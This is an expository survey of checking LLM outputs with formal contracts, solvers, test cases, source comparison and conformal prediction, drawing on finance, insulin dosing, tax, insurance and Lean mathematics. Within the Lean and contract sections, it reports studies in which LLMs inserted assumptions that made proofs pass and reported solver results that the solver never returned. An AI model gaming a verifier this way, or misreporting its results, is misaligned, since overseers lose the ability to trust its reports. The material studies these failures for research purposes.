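A program can calculate correctly and still use the wrong formula for the question. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) addresses this with a library of 250 "contracts", one for each family of financial formulas. Each contract specifies when its formula applies, which inputs it needs, which values are plausible and which conventions are ambiguous. An LLM selects a contract, fills in the inputs and judges whether any ambiguity remains, and ordinary code does the rest.

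The loan contract, for example, takes interest rates as decimals. If the LLM enters 6 for a 6% loan, the code rejects it, because the contract allows only rates below 1. A rate of 0.5 could mean 50% or 0.5%, so the system asks the user which is right.

Simpler methods did better than VerifiQuant on ordinary questions. Ko and colleagues compared it with an LLM that saw the same contracts but wrote its own program, and with the same LLM prompted to check the question first. They also used 80 trap questions with no single valid numerical answer.

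| System | Correct, of 250 ordinary questions | Wrong number on ordinary questions | Gave a number on trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM writes a program | 96.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| LLM checks the question, then writes a program | 92.0% | 0.9% | 27.5% |
| VerifiQuant | 81.2% | 2.8% | 10.4% |

In one trap, an altered share price implied a weekly gain of 6,500%. Both simpler systems reported that gain, but VerifiQuant stopped because its contract rejects changes above 200%. The traps favour VerifiQuant, since the researchers built them from the checks in its contracts. Even so, it did slightly worse on questions with a missing input, giving a number for 10% of them while the prompted LLM never gave one.

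In another version, an LLM read the contract's checks in stages and then wrote its own program. This version gave a number on only 8.8% of the traps, so running fixed code was not what reduced the false numbers. But it answered fewer ordinary questions than VerifiQuant, 74.8% against 84.0%, mostly because its programs failed to run.

VerifiQuant also gives a scope signal when no contract in its library applies. To test it, the researchers cut the library to 50 formula families and asked 199 questions that needed other formulas. VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and answered 7.0% correctly, while the LLM that wrote its own programs answered 95.0% correctly. VerifiQuant gave wrong numbers about as often as the LLM did (4.0% versus 4.5%).

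The scope signal therefore made the system no more accurate. It shows whether an approved formula supports an answer, which matters to a bank if its rules forbid staff from relying on anything else. An analyst exploring an idea would lose many good answers for little benefit. The loss was also large on 80 questions labelled by five people with financial training, where VerifiQuant answered only 7 of the 34 they considered answerable.

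### An insulin app with a fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, combines a conversational interface with a fixed program for adjusting insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025, under number K253281, as substantially equivalent to an existing dose calculator. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software then determines the next instruction "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider".

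The program changes a dose by at most 20% unless the clinician chooses differently. If the patient reports a symptom the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

Neither of the FDA's public documents mentions a language model. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". The claim that patients talk to an LLM comes from the company. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared medical software of this kind. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm and the LLM as handling the conversation.

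The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as new languages and new ways of entering data. UpDoc can make these changes without applying again, but each one must preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, identifies errors in the facts the LLM extracts as the main remaining risk. Suppose a patient's fasting blood sugar is 118, within a target range of 80 to 130, but the software records 180. The protocol might then raise a dose of 20 units to as much as 24, although the patient needed no increase. The calculation would be correct, and the 20% limit would reduce the harm but not prevent it. A simple safeguard would be to show the patient the recorded number before calculating the dose.

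The FDA's summary lists software, cybersecurity and usability tests but no clinical testing, and it omits how often the conversation software misrecords what patients report. A hospital would need to know that error rate more than anything else before adopting the app. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA placed advice on adjusting insulin high on its risk grid. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the evidence the agency has in mind would depend on a product's position on that grid, not on whether it contains an LLM.

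### Writing law as code

A statute is much harder to turn into a program than an insulin protocol, which a clinician can set up in a form. Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, the same structure that led an LLM to produce contradictory rules from Ryanair's refund policy. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language designed for this structure. In Catala, a default rule applies unless an exception's conditions are met.

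Section 121 of the US tax code, for instance, lets people exclude from their income up to $250,000 of the profit from selling their main home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. On a profit of $300,000, a single seller who qualifies would report $50,000, and a qualifying couple would report nothing. Catala keeps the two paragraphs separate, whereas a programmer using an ordinary language might merge them into one condition. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that the code for each unit of law comes directly after its text. A lawyer can then compare the text with the code, and an amendment to one paragraph is easier to trace to the code that must change.

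Merigoux and colleagues used the programming language Catala to implement France's family benefits and found a bug in the official software. They recommend Catala for areas such as tax, benefits and pensions, where the law defines its terms well and rarely calls for judgement.

LLMs can do some of the translation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8% of the time. The compiler accepts such code even if it misstates the law.

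Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had LLMs turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each box on a form. Software ran the programs on sample tax returns and sent any function that gave a wrong value back to the LLM for repair. The researchers then tested the programs on returns that accountants had written separately. GPT-6's programs got all of these returns right, compared with 66% when GPT-6 calculated the returns directly with access to web search.

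Most of the improvement came from having the model write a program rather than from repairing it. GPT-6's programs for the 2025 tax year were right on 95% of returns before any repair. With Claude Opus 5.5, a standard debugging method reached 95% and the new repair method only 85%. The published percentages suggest that the programs were tested on 40 returns and the direct answers on 50, so the comparison may not be exact.

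A perfect score on the test returns does not establish that the whole program is correct, because the returns exercised about 73% of its branches (the alternative paths it can take). Han and colleagues also compared 50 functions written by Opus 5.5 with a reference program. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Six of these differences came from errors by Opus, and one came from an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

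### What an error costs in tax

A count of correct returns says little about what the wrong ones would cost. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, estimated an average cost per return on 100 invented cases under nine simplified sections of US tax law. They assigned costs as follows:

- A correct answer costs nothing.
- An answer that is too high costs the amount overpaid.
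- An answer that is too low costs 20% of the shortfall, if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the true tax. A smaller shortfall costs nothing.
- A refusal to answer costs $270, the average American's cost of filing.

Suppose a system handles four returns. It gets one right, overstates the tax on one by $100, understates a true tax of $20,000 by $6,000 on another, and refuses the last. These outcomes cost the taxpayers $0, $100, $1,200, and $270 respectively, for a total of $1,570, or $392.50 per return. Refusing all four would have cost $270 per return.

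The researchers compared direct calculation with methods that used Prolog, a logic programming language. In some tests, the LLM wrote both the rules and the facts in Prolog. In others, it received rules that people had already translated, along with similar solved cases, and wrote only the facts.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
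| OpenAI o3 writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-4.1 writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-5 writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

GPT-4.1 with hand-written rules had one more correct answer than GPT-5, yet its average cost was nearly 16 times as high, because its errors were much larger. Accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed cut GPT-4.1's cost to $40.08. The same precaution raised GPT-5's cost from $15.78 to $29.28, since it caused more refusals. (In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues credit the $15.78 to two matching answers, but their results table gives it to a single attempt.)

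Refusals account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so GPT-5's nine errors added only $2.28 per return. The $15.78 estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about $5 to $26. It is also somewhat low, because a taxpayer who underpays by $4,000 still owes the money and perhaps interest. Most importantly, it leaves out the cost of translating the rules by hand.

### The price of fixed rules

That cost can be considerable. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the US government's free tax-filing service, took $16 million and more than two years to build. If a system saved each taxpayer $254, the difference between $270 and $15.78, about 63,000 returns would cover the $16 million. This estimate is rough because Direct File was a complete filing service, while the $15.78 comes from nine simplified sections of law. But it shows why fixed rules make most sense when a firm applies them to many cases.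 The lender's 40% limit is an easy case because one line of code can check every application.

Firms also have to maintain the rules. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium enterprises, and compared its results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. Adding one transitional provision from outside the main text of the law, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A bank that changes its debt limit in July likewise has to decide which limit applies to someone who applied in June.

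Some standards cannot be translated into formal rules. Bae's German comparison case includes an exception that depends on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital. A program can store an official's judgement on that question but cannot make it.

A fixed program also ignores any information it has no field for. Suppose an applicant's debt payments come to 41% of income, but a letter in the file says that a car loan ends next week. A credit officer might approve the application, whereas the program refuses it. The bank could add a field for debts that are about to end, but it cannot foresee every such letter, so it is better to have the LLM flag unusual information and pass the case to an officer. This preserves some discretion but requires more reviews and makes treatment less uniform.

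### Choosing between the two designs

Whether to have a program produce the output or to check the model's finished answer depends mainly on the output. If written rules determine a decision or number, a program can produce it directly. If customers can ask anything about a policy and expect a reply in ordinary language, checking the finished answer is more practical, because the firm can rarely design a form for every question in advance.

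| Task | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Applying a debt limit to loan applications | The LLM extracts the figures and a program decides |
| Screening patients for a trial | The LLM extracts the facts, a solver decides and a clinician reviews the assumptions |
| Answering questions about a refund policy | The LLM answers and a solver checks the answer |
| Judging whether a request for leniency is reasonable | The LLM summarises the file and a person decides |

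A firm that has already formalised its rules can use both designs at once. Hall and Eiers used their covenant formulas to check answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5, accepting an answer only if it matched the formula's result. This check caught 95.6% of Sonnet's errors and wrongly flagged 5.7% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, a bank using it would accept about 92 answers, 99.9% of them correct, and send about eight to an analyst. With the formulas alone, the bank would get answers to nearly all 100 questions, about five of them wrong.

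If one error costs the lender as much as 250 reviews, those five errors would cost as much as 1,250 reviews. The combined system would cost the equivalent of about 41, with about eight for the reviews themselves and 33 for the errors that got through. Sonnet's role in writing the reference answers probably makes this result look better than it would be in practice. Even so, the difference is large enough that a lender with costly errors should consider running both and sending a case for review whenever they disagree.

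## Errors that pass a formal check

A solver or fixed program can make no logical errors and still approve a wrong answer, because it uses only the facts as recorded and the rules as translated. A hypothetical insurance claim shows how this can happen.

A home insurance policy covers water damage from a burst pipe unless the home was empty for more than 60 days in a row or the heating was off during a frost. It also requires the customer to take reasonable care of the pipes. A customer writes that a pipe burst while the family was away from 10 January to 2 March, that the heating was on and that they had "looked after everything". An LLM replies: "Yes, you are covered. Your home was empty for 51 days, which is within the 60-day limit, so we will pay for the damage." Software translates the exchange into logic, and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy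 model. The answer can still be wrong in six ways.

The family may really have left on 10 December, in which case they had been away for 82 days. The proof looks normal because the solver takes the dates as given. The false date shows only when somebody compares it with evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's memory, such as a flight booking or water meter readings.

The LLM may mistranslate the question. If the customer had asked whether the insurer pays for a new pipe, and the LLM had written a formula about water damage instead, the solver would have proved a true statement that answers a different question. Translating the formula back into plain English and comparing it with the customer's message can reveal the error.

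A mistranslated rule is more dangerous because it affects every customer. If the LLM joined the two exclusions with "and" instead of "or", the policy model would approve a customer who had switched off the heating, as long as the home had been empty for 60 days or less. Testing each exclusion on its own would expose the error.

A rule can also be missing or out of date. If the insurer cut the limit from 60 days to 30 when the customer last renewed, a policy model that still uses 60 days will produce valid proofs about a contract that no longer applies. The list of rules behind the finding shows this error only if it includes the dates each rule was in force.

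The LLM's translation also turned "looked after everything" into "the customer took reasonable care". An adjuster might spend an hour deciding whether the customer did, but the LLM decided it while translating. A true-or-false variable with a vague word in its name, such as "reasonable", is a sign of this problem. The insurer can list such variables and let only a person set them.

Finally, the LLM's reply goes further than the solver's proof. The solver proved that the policy covers the damage if the stated facts are true, but the LLM wrote "we will pay" before anyone had checked those facts or deducted the customer's share of the cost. Comparing the reply with the proven formula reveals the error, and fixed wording such as "On the facts you gave us, your policy covers this damage" would prevent it.

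The origin of a fault also matters. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of formally stated mathematical problems, distinguishes errors in translating a source text from cases where the source itself lacks detail or does not say what was intended. An engineer can correct a bad translation but not unclear wording in the source, as in Ryanair's refund policy.

### Whether translations keep the meaning

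In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested how well five LLMs translate contracts into logic. Each item paired a passage from a real non-disclosure agreement with a statement, and the system had to decide whether the passage entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open.

The researchers had to relabel the items because the original labels reflected ordinary interpretation rather than strict logic. Of about 210 statements labelled as entailed, 71 were open under strict logic. One agreement, for example, lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Many readers would conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators with the same guidelines agreed on just 81% of labels.

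The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Correct when the LLM answered directly | Correct when the LLM translated and a solver decided | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "open" would have scored 48%. Only Claude did better with the solver, although the solver made it much more cautious. It wrongly treated an open statement as entailed in 3.9% of items, down from 20.3%. That is still nearly ten times the hypothetical lender's limit of 0.4%. The error rate among approved statements alone would be higher, since 3.9% is a share of all items.

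Some errors came from assumptions the LLM added. One clause required a party to return materials on request, but the LLM's translation also included permissions and surviving obligations that are not in the clause.

Claude scored highest, at 83.0%, when prompted to classify the statements from the formulas itself, as if it had run the solver. But all five models often reported a result that the real solver did not return, including GPT-OSS in 15.3% of cases and Qwen in 52.5% (28.6% excluding unusable programs). Because an LLM's statement that a proof succeeded is not evidence that the proof exists, an insurer's own software has to run the solver and store the result.

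*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi et al., 2025) tested seven LLMs on nine claims under a simplified hospital cash insurance policy, ten times each. The models were right 78% to 88% of the time when they answered directly. When they first encoded the policy and the claims as a logic program, accuracy ranged from 41% to 89%, and six of the seven did worse than when they answered directly.

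DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote "and" where the policy meant "or", as in the burst-pipe example. Its program excluded a claimant only if the person was both 80 or older and hurt in a listed activity such as skydiving, although the policy excluded anyone who met either condition. GPT-4o sometimes passed the date of the claim to a rule that expected the claimant's age. The test had only nine questions and the models are now old, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The errors are more useful to study because they are easy to overlook in a long file of rules.

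Newer models still turn the same law into different rules. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine LLMs formalise ten provisions of EU law. They then used a solver to search each pair of formalisations for cases on which the two gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one case. Pairs with more similar structures were no more likely to agree, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken two similar versions for equivalent ones.

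The models had only the text of each provision, without the guidelines or case law a lawyer would consult, so models with those sources might disagree less. But the method also misses errors that the formalisations share. Under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, a term that the supplier drafted in advance always counts as not individually negotiated. Two models' formalisations used this as the full definition and omitted other ways a term can qualify, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. ARc's comparison of several translations has the same weakness.

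LLMs also fail on exceptions to exceptions, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026). These rules take the form "A applies unless B, unless C overrides B" and are common in insurance policies. For example, a policy might exclude empty homes unless the customer drained the pipes, but still exclude any home that was empty for more than six months.

### Formal statements that mean something else

Mathematics provides some of the clearest cases of a computer accepting a formal statement that its author did not intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement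 as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

Lean will accept a proof of a faulty statement if the statement can be proved. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their software flagged 4,833 possible defects and certified 398 as real, including false theorems and theorems with contradictory premises. Many of the problems appear in several variants, so these counts do not give an error rate.

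In one problem formalized in Lean, the premises required that no number smaller than N have a certain property. Lean's definition made the property true for zero, so the premises contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them. A valid proof of the Lean theorem would prove nothing about the original problem.

Arithmetic can also differ from what people expect. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. If the lender wrote its 40% rule in Lean as payments divided by income, an applicant with debts and no income would have a ratio of zero and pass. The lender's SMT rule avoids this problem because it multiplies income by 0.4 instead of dividing by income.

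Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether LLMs distort a translation to make a proof succeed in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English and ran each condition three times. When a model wrote both the translation and the proof, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of its outputs. The researchers found no systematic cheating, even when they told the model which answer to prove. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

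The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two steps and told the model to keep its translation fixed while it wrote the proof. GPT-5 added an invented assumption in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it assumed the conclusion. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself.

An automatic comparison with the fixed translation detects added assumptions but not a translation that was wrong from the start, which was DeepSeek-R1's more common error. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and an LLM judge missed the change.

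Overstated conclusions also occur with formal proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena estimates that, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume so. An insurer creates the same impression if it puts "formally verified" beside a whole reply when the solver checked only the 60-day limit.

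### Checking the translation

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) does this with fixed rules. In its example, a formula had lost its reference to a building, and the omission was easy to see because the sentence produced from the formula didn't mention the building either.

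Using LLMs for both the back-translation and the comparison is much less reliable. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reproduced a test in which one LLM translated formal statements back into ordinary language and another judged whether they matched the originals. The judge rated 97% of the translations correct, but when the researchers checked by hand, only 67% were.

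Repeated self-review by an AI has similar limits. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, found three false statements that had survived several rounds of self-review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs until a person found counterexamples.

Test cases catch errors that a reader of the rules may miss, especially if experts write the tests independently of the code. According to Bae, a program for French income tax passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018 that lawyers at the tax administration had written and kept private. The insurer could ask its claims staff for similar cases, with at least one for every exclusion and exception.

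The solver can also help choose the cases. Vernie and Grabmair had an LLM turn the differences between formalisations into short stories, such as one about a gym member disputing a clause that limits compensation for injuries. A lawyer can judge such a story without reading logic. But the stories are also LLM output, and the researchers did not test whether they always matched the formulas.

Wang and colleagues suggest asking lawyers about missing assumptions as well. When a conclusion does not follow, the solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. If the customer's son had slept in the house every Saturday, for example, the lawyer might have to decide whether the house was "empty" during the week. This takes much less time than reviewing the whole policy, but it does not reveal assumptions the LLM has already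 added to the translation.

### Missing and outdated rules

A solver cannot detect a missing rule. Even a search for related passages may miss it, because the clause that decides a case is often in a different part of the document. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example from American health insurance. A search for insulin pumps finds passages about diabetes education and nutrition, but the conditions for covering a pump are under "Durable Medical Equipment".

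The researchers trained a search model on about 1.6 million labelled examples to find the passages that determine whether an insurance plan covers a given procedure. About 20 certified specialists in medical billing codes had marked these passages in 172 insurance documents. The researchers recommend sending a case to a person when no passage scores above a set threshold. This helps when the search finds nothing, but not when it finds a relevant clause and misses the exception to it.

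Outdated rules need a different check. Bae tests each rule using the version in force on the date of each case, rather than today's version. In the burst-pipe claim, the software should use the policy version in force on the day of the damage, even if the customer asks months later. The insurer should also rerun old test cases after every change, because a new clause can alter how existing ones apply.

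### "Reasonable", "suitable" and other open terms

Some terms have no complete definition to translate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law in 1961. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Hart described a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a family car, but whether it covers an ambulance is open to argument.

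Legislators often choose words such as "reasonable" and "fair" deliberately. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that these terms give courts the discretion to decide case by case. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours turning suitable law into code but acknowledges that these words resist formalisation "because they are supposed to".

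Formalising a term like "reasonable care" or "suitable" decides cases before anyone knows their facts. If an insurer defines reasonable care as heating of at least 12°C, a customer who drained the pipes and turned the heating off fails the test. If a bank defines a "suitable" portfolio for clients over 70 as one with at most 30% in shares, a portfolio with more shares counts as unsuitable even for a wealthy 75-year-old who is investing for grandchildren. The definition also shifts the decision from an adjuster or court to whoever writes the rule.

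Asking an LLM instead does not avoid the choice. The American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes one correct meaning exists and that the model can supply it. In the burst-pipe claim, the LLM applied one meaning of "reasonable care", and nobody noticed that others were possible.

People also formalise the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. The researchers conclude that every encoding is an interpretation. Differences in coding style probably explain some of the disagreement, since the coders had not yet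 agreed on common terms.

Supporters of formalisation can reply that someone always has to decide what "reasonable" means. An adjuster may apply a standard that nobody else sees, whereas a customer, an ombudsman or a court can examine and challenge a written 12°C threshold, which also treats customers alike. Merigoux and colleagues' work on French housing benefits, for instance, revealed small interpretive choices through legal analysis and interviews, according to Bae.

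Vernie and Grabmair found a more controversial example in the EU AI Act, involving police software that sorts people by race from their facial geometry. Four models' formalisations prohibited the software and four allowed it. The formalisations differed on whether an exception for law enforcement applies only to lawfully acquired data, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also read the exception differently. Writing out both versions gave lawyers a specific question to argue about.

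The reply is persuasive only if people outside the firm can see the definition and someone has the power to depart from it. A threshold hidden in a policy model is no easier to contest than an adjuster's private view. *Closing the Loop* adds that an open-textured rule may have no single correct formalisation, and describes deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules as better candidates for formalisation.

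A sensible compromise is to formalise only the clear cases. The insurer could treat care as reasonable if the heating stayed above 12°C and someone visited every week, and as unreasonable if the customer ignored a written warning about a leaking pipe. An adjuster would then need to review only the cases in between, which Hart called the penumbra.

### Comparing claims with source documents

Much of an insurance file consists of facts and descriptions that policy rules cannot verify, but software can compare an LLM's text with its source documents. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)*, built such a system for a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The expert may not send confidential case files to an outside service, so a small language model writes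 the reports on a local computer.

The software checks the file against logical rules before the model writes anything. For a chapter about the damage, the file must contain the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party concerned and a description of the damage. Otherwise, the software does not call the model. If the file contains a safety-critical term, the software also requires a type of failure and a risk class. These checks prevent the model from filling gaps in the file with plausible details.

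After the model writes a chapter, the software compares it with the source material. Dates, numbers and identifiers must match exactly, apart from their format. The software accepts 03.11.2024 as a match for 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO where the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. For ordinary sentences, it combines five measures of similarity in wording and meaning. It shows the expert the unsupported claims and omitted source information that it finds.

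The researchers planted false statements and removed important information to test each component 100 times:

| What the software checks | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information before writing | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

Even exact matching missed 17% of the false values. The software cannot compare a value it fails to recognise, so the results depend on how well its patterns cover the ways people write dates and serial numbers. False statements are even harder to detect, because they can closely resemble true ones. For example, "The pipe burst although the heating was on" and "The pipe burst because the heating was off" share most of their words. If a chapter contains two false statements and the software has an independent 72% chance of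 detecting each, it catches both only about 52% of the time.

Sigloch and Benzmüller also tested correct statements but do not report how often the software wrongly flagged them. Without that figure, a firm cannot tell how many needless checks the software would cause.

The expert completed three reports with the system and three comparable ones without it, and was 30% faster on average when using the system. Writing time halved, but the final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are too few for a reliable estimate of the time saved, but the longer review is a warning for any firm that expects automatic checks to make reviewing quicker.

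Source comparison also cannot catch a wrong departure date that the LLM has copied accurately from the customer's email.

### Conformal prediction

When neither a rule nor a document settles a question, the insurer can use past decisions to work out when to trust a model's judgement. Conformal prediction uses those decisions to turn the model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

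Suppose a model estimates the probability that an adjuster would find that a customer took reasonable care. The insurer collects n past claims that adjusters have already decided. Each claim gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the adjuster's verdict, so a high score means that the model did badly. If α is the error rate that the insurer will accept, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the threshold:

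q = the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". For a new claim, the insurer keeps every verdict y whose score is no higher than q:

C = {y : 1 − p(y) ≤ q}

If the new claim resembles the past ones, C contains the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − α.

With 19 past claims and α at 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the eighteenth score is 0.65, the insurer keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives a new claim a 92% chance of "reasonable" and an 8% chance of "not reasonable", only "reasonable" remains, so the insurer can accept that verdict automatically. If the probabilities are 58% and 42%, both verdicts remain, and an adjuster decides.

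The formula assumes that the new claim comes from the same source as the 19 past ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of falling in the first 18. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not well calibrated, though more claims go to adjusters when the probabilities are poor.

The 90% guarantee covers all claims, not just those that the insurer handles automatically. A set with both verdicts always contains the right one, so every error is in a set with only one verdict. If 40 of 100 claims get both verdicts and go to an adjuster, and the method errs on ten, all ten errors are among the other 60, which is an error rate of about 17%. An insurer that wants at most 10% errors among automatic decisions has to test those decisions separately.

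A stricter limit also requires more past claims. For an error rate of 0.4%, the formula requires at least 249, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list. Supporting the same limit with 95% confidence takes 750 clean cases. The conformal guarantee requires fewer because it holds on average over all the samples of past claims that the insurer might have drawn, so one particular sample can give a worse result.

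The most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. The guarantee no longer holds if the insurer sets its threshold on claims from mild winters and a severe frost follows, or if it changes the policy wording or the model. Researchers have developed versions of the guarantee for some kinds of change, but these need information or assumptions about how the cases have changed.

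Researchers also apply the method to translation itself. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), for example, combines it with checks of meaning to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, which describes the order of events. If the past translations are mislabeled, the method reproduces those errors. Likewise, a set of verdicts on "reasonable care" predicts what the insurer's adjusters would decide, but a court may disagree with them.

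### Matching checks to errors

The checks work best together, because each misses some errors that another can catch. In the burst-pipe claim, testing the rules can catch an "and" that should be an "or", but not a false departure date, which can be caught by checking the flight booking.

| Error | Check | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| False input fact | Compare it with an independent document | The document is missing, forged or also wrong |
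| Mistranslated question | Translate the formula back with fixed templates, and compare several translations | All the translations share the same misreading |
| Mistranslated rule | Run test cases written by experts, and examine cases that two versions decide differently | Nobody thought of the case that matters, or both versions share the error |
| Missing or outdated rule | Search the whole policy for exceptions, and select rules by the date of the event | The search misses an exception, or nobody records a change |
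| Vague legal term | Formalise only clear cases, and use conformal prediction or an adjuster for the rest | New cases differ from past ones, or a court disagrees |
| Overstated conclusion | Generate the reply from the proven formula, with its assumptions | The customer overlooks the assumptions |

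## Records, human review and who answers for an error

Some errors get past every check and are often discovered late. Suppose the hypothetical lender refuses an applicant on 12 May, and the applicant complains the following January that the lender used the wrong income. By then the lender may have changed its LLM, its prompt and its lending policy. Without a record from May, nobody can work out whether the refusal was right or what went wrong.

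### A record for one refusal

The entry below assumes that the LLM extracts the figures, a solver applies the 40% debt limit and an officer approves the result. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing any character in the file changes the code.

| Part of the record | Entry for 12 May | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Application, April payslip and credit report, with a hash of each | Check that the stored files still match their hashes |
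| Language model | Vendor's dated version, prompt version 14, temperature 0 | Run it again, if the vendor still offers that version |
| Extracted figures | Income $4,000 (payslip, page 1); payments $1,720 (credit report, page 3, plus the new loan) | Read the figures in the documents |
| Rule | Lending policy 7.2, in force since 1 March, approved by the head of credit policy | Compare it with the written policy of that date |
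| Formal translation | (=> (> payments (* 0.4 income)) refuse) | Test it on other cases |
| Solver result | The rule, the two figures and "do not refuse" cannot all hold, so refusal follows | Repeat the proof with another solver |
| Human review | Officer 311 opened the payslip and approved the refusal after six minutes | Question the officer and compare other reviews |
| Override | None | Count how often this officer overrides the system |
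| Notice | "Debt payments too high in relation to income" | Compare the reason with the rule applied |

An auditor can repeat the division and the proof in seconds and should get the same result. Running the LLM again is less useful, because the vendor may have retired that version, and even the same version can produce different text from the same prompt. The bank should therefore store the model's output from May.

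The entry does not prove that the payslip was genuine, that the vendor ran the version it named, or that the officer read the payslip after opening it. The auditor has to take these things on trust or look for evidence elsewhere. One entry also cannot show that the bank logged every refusal, but an auditor can compare the number of entries with the number of refusal letters.

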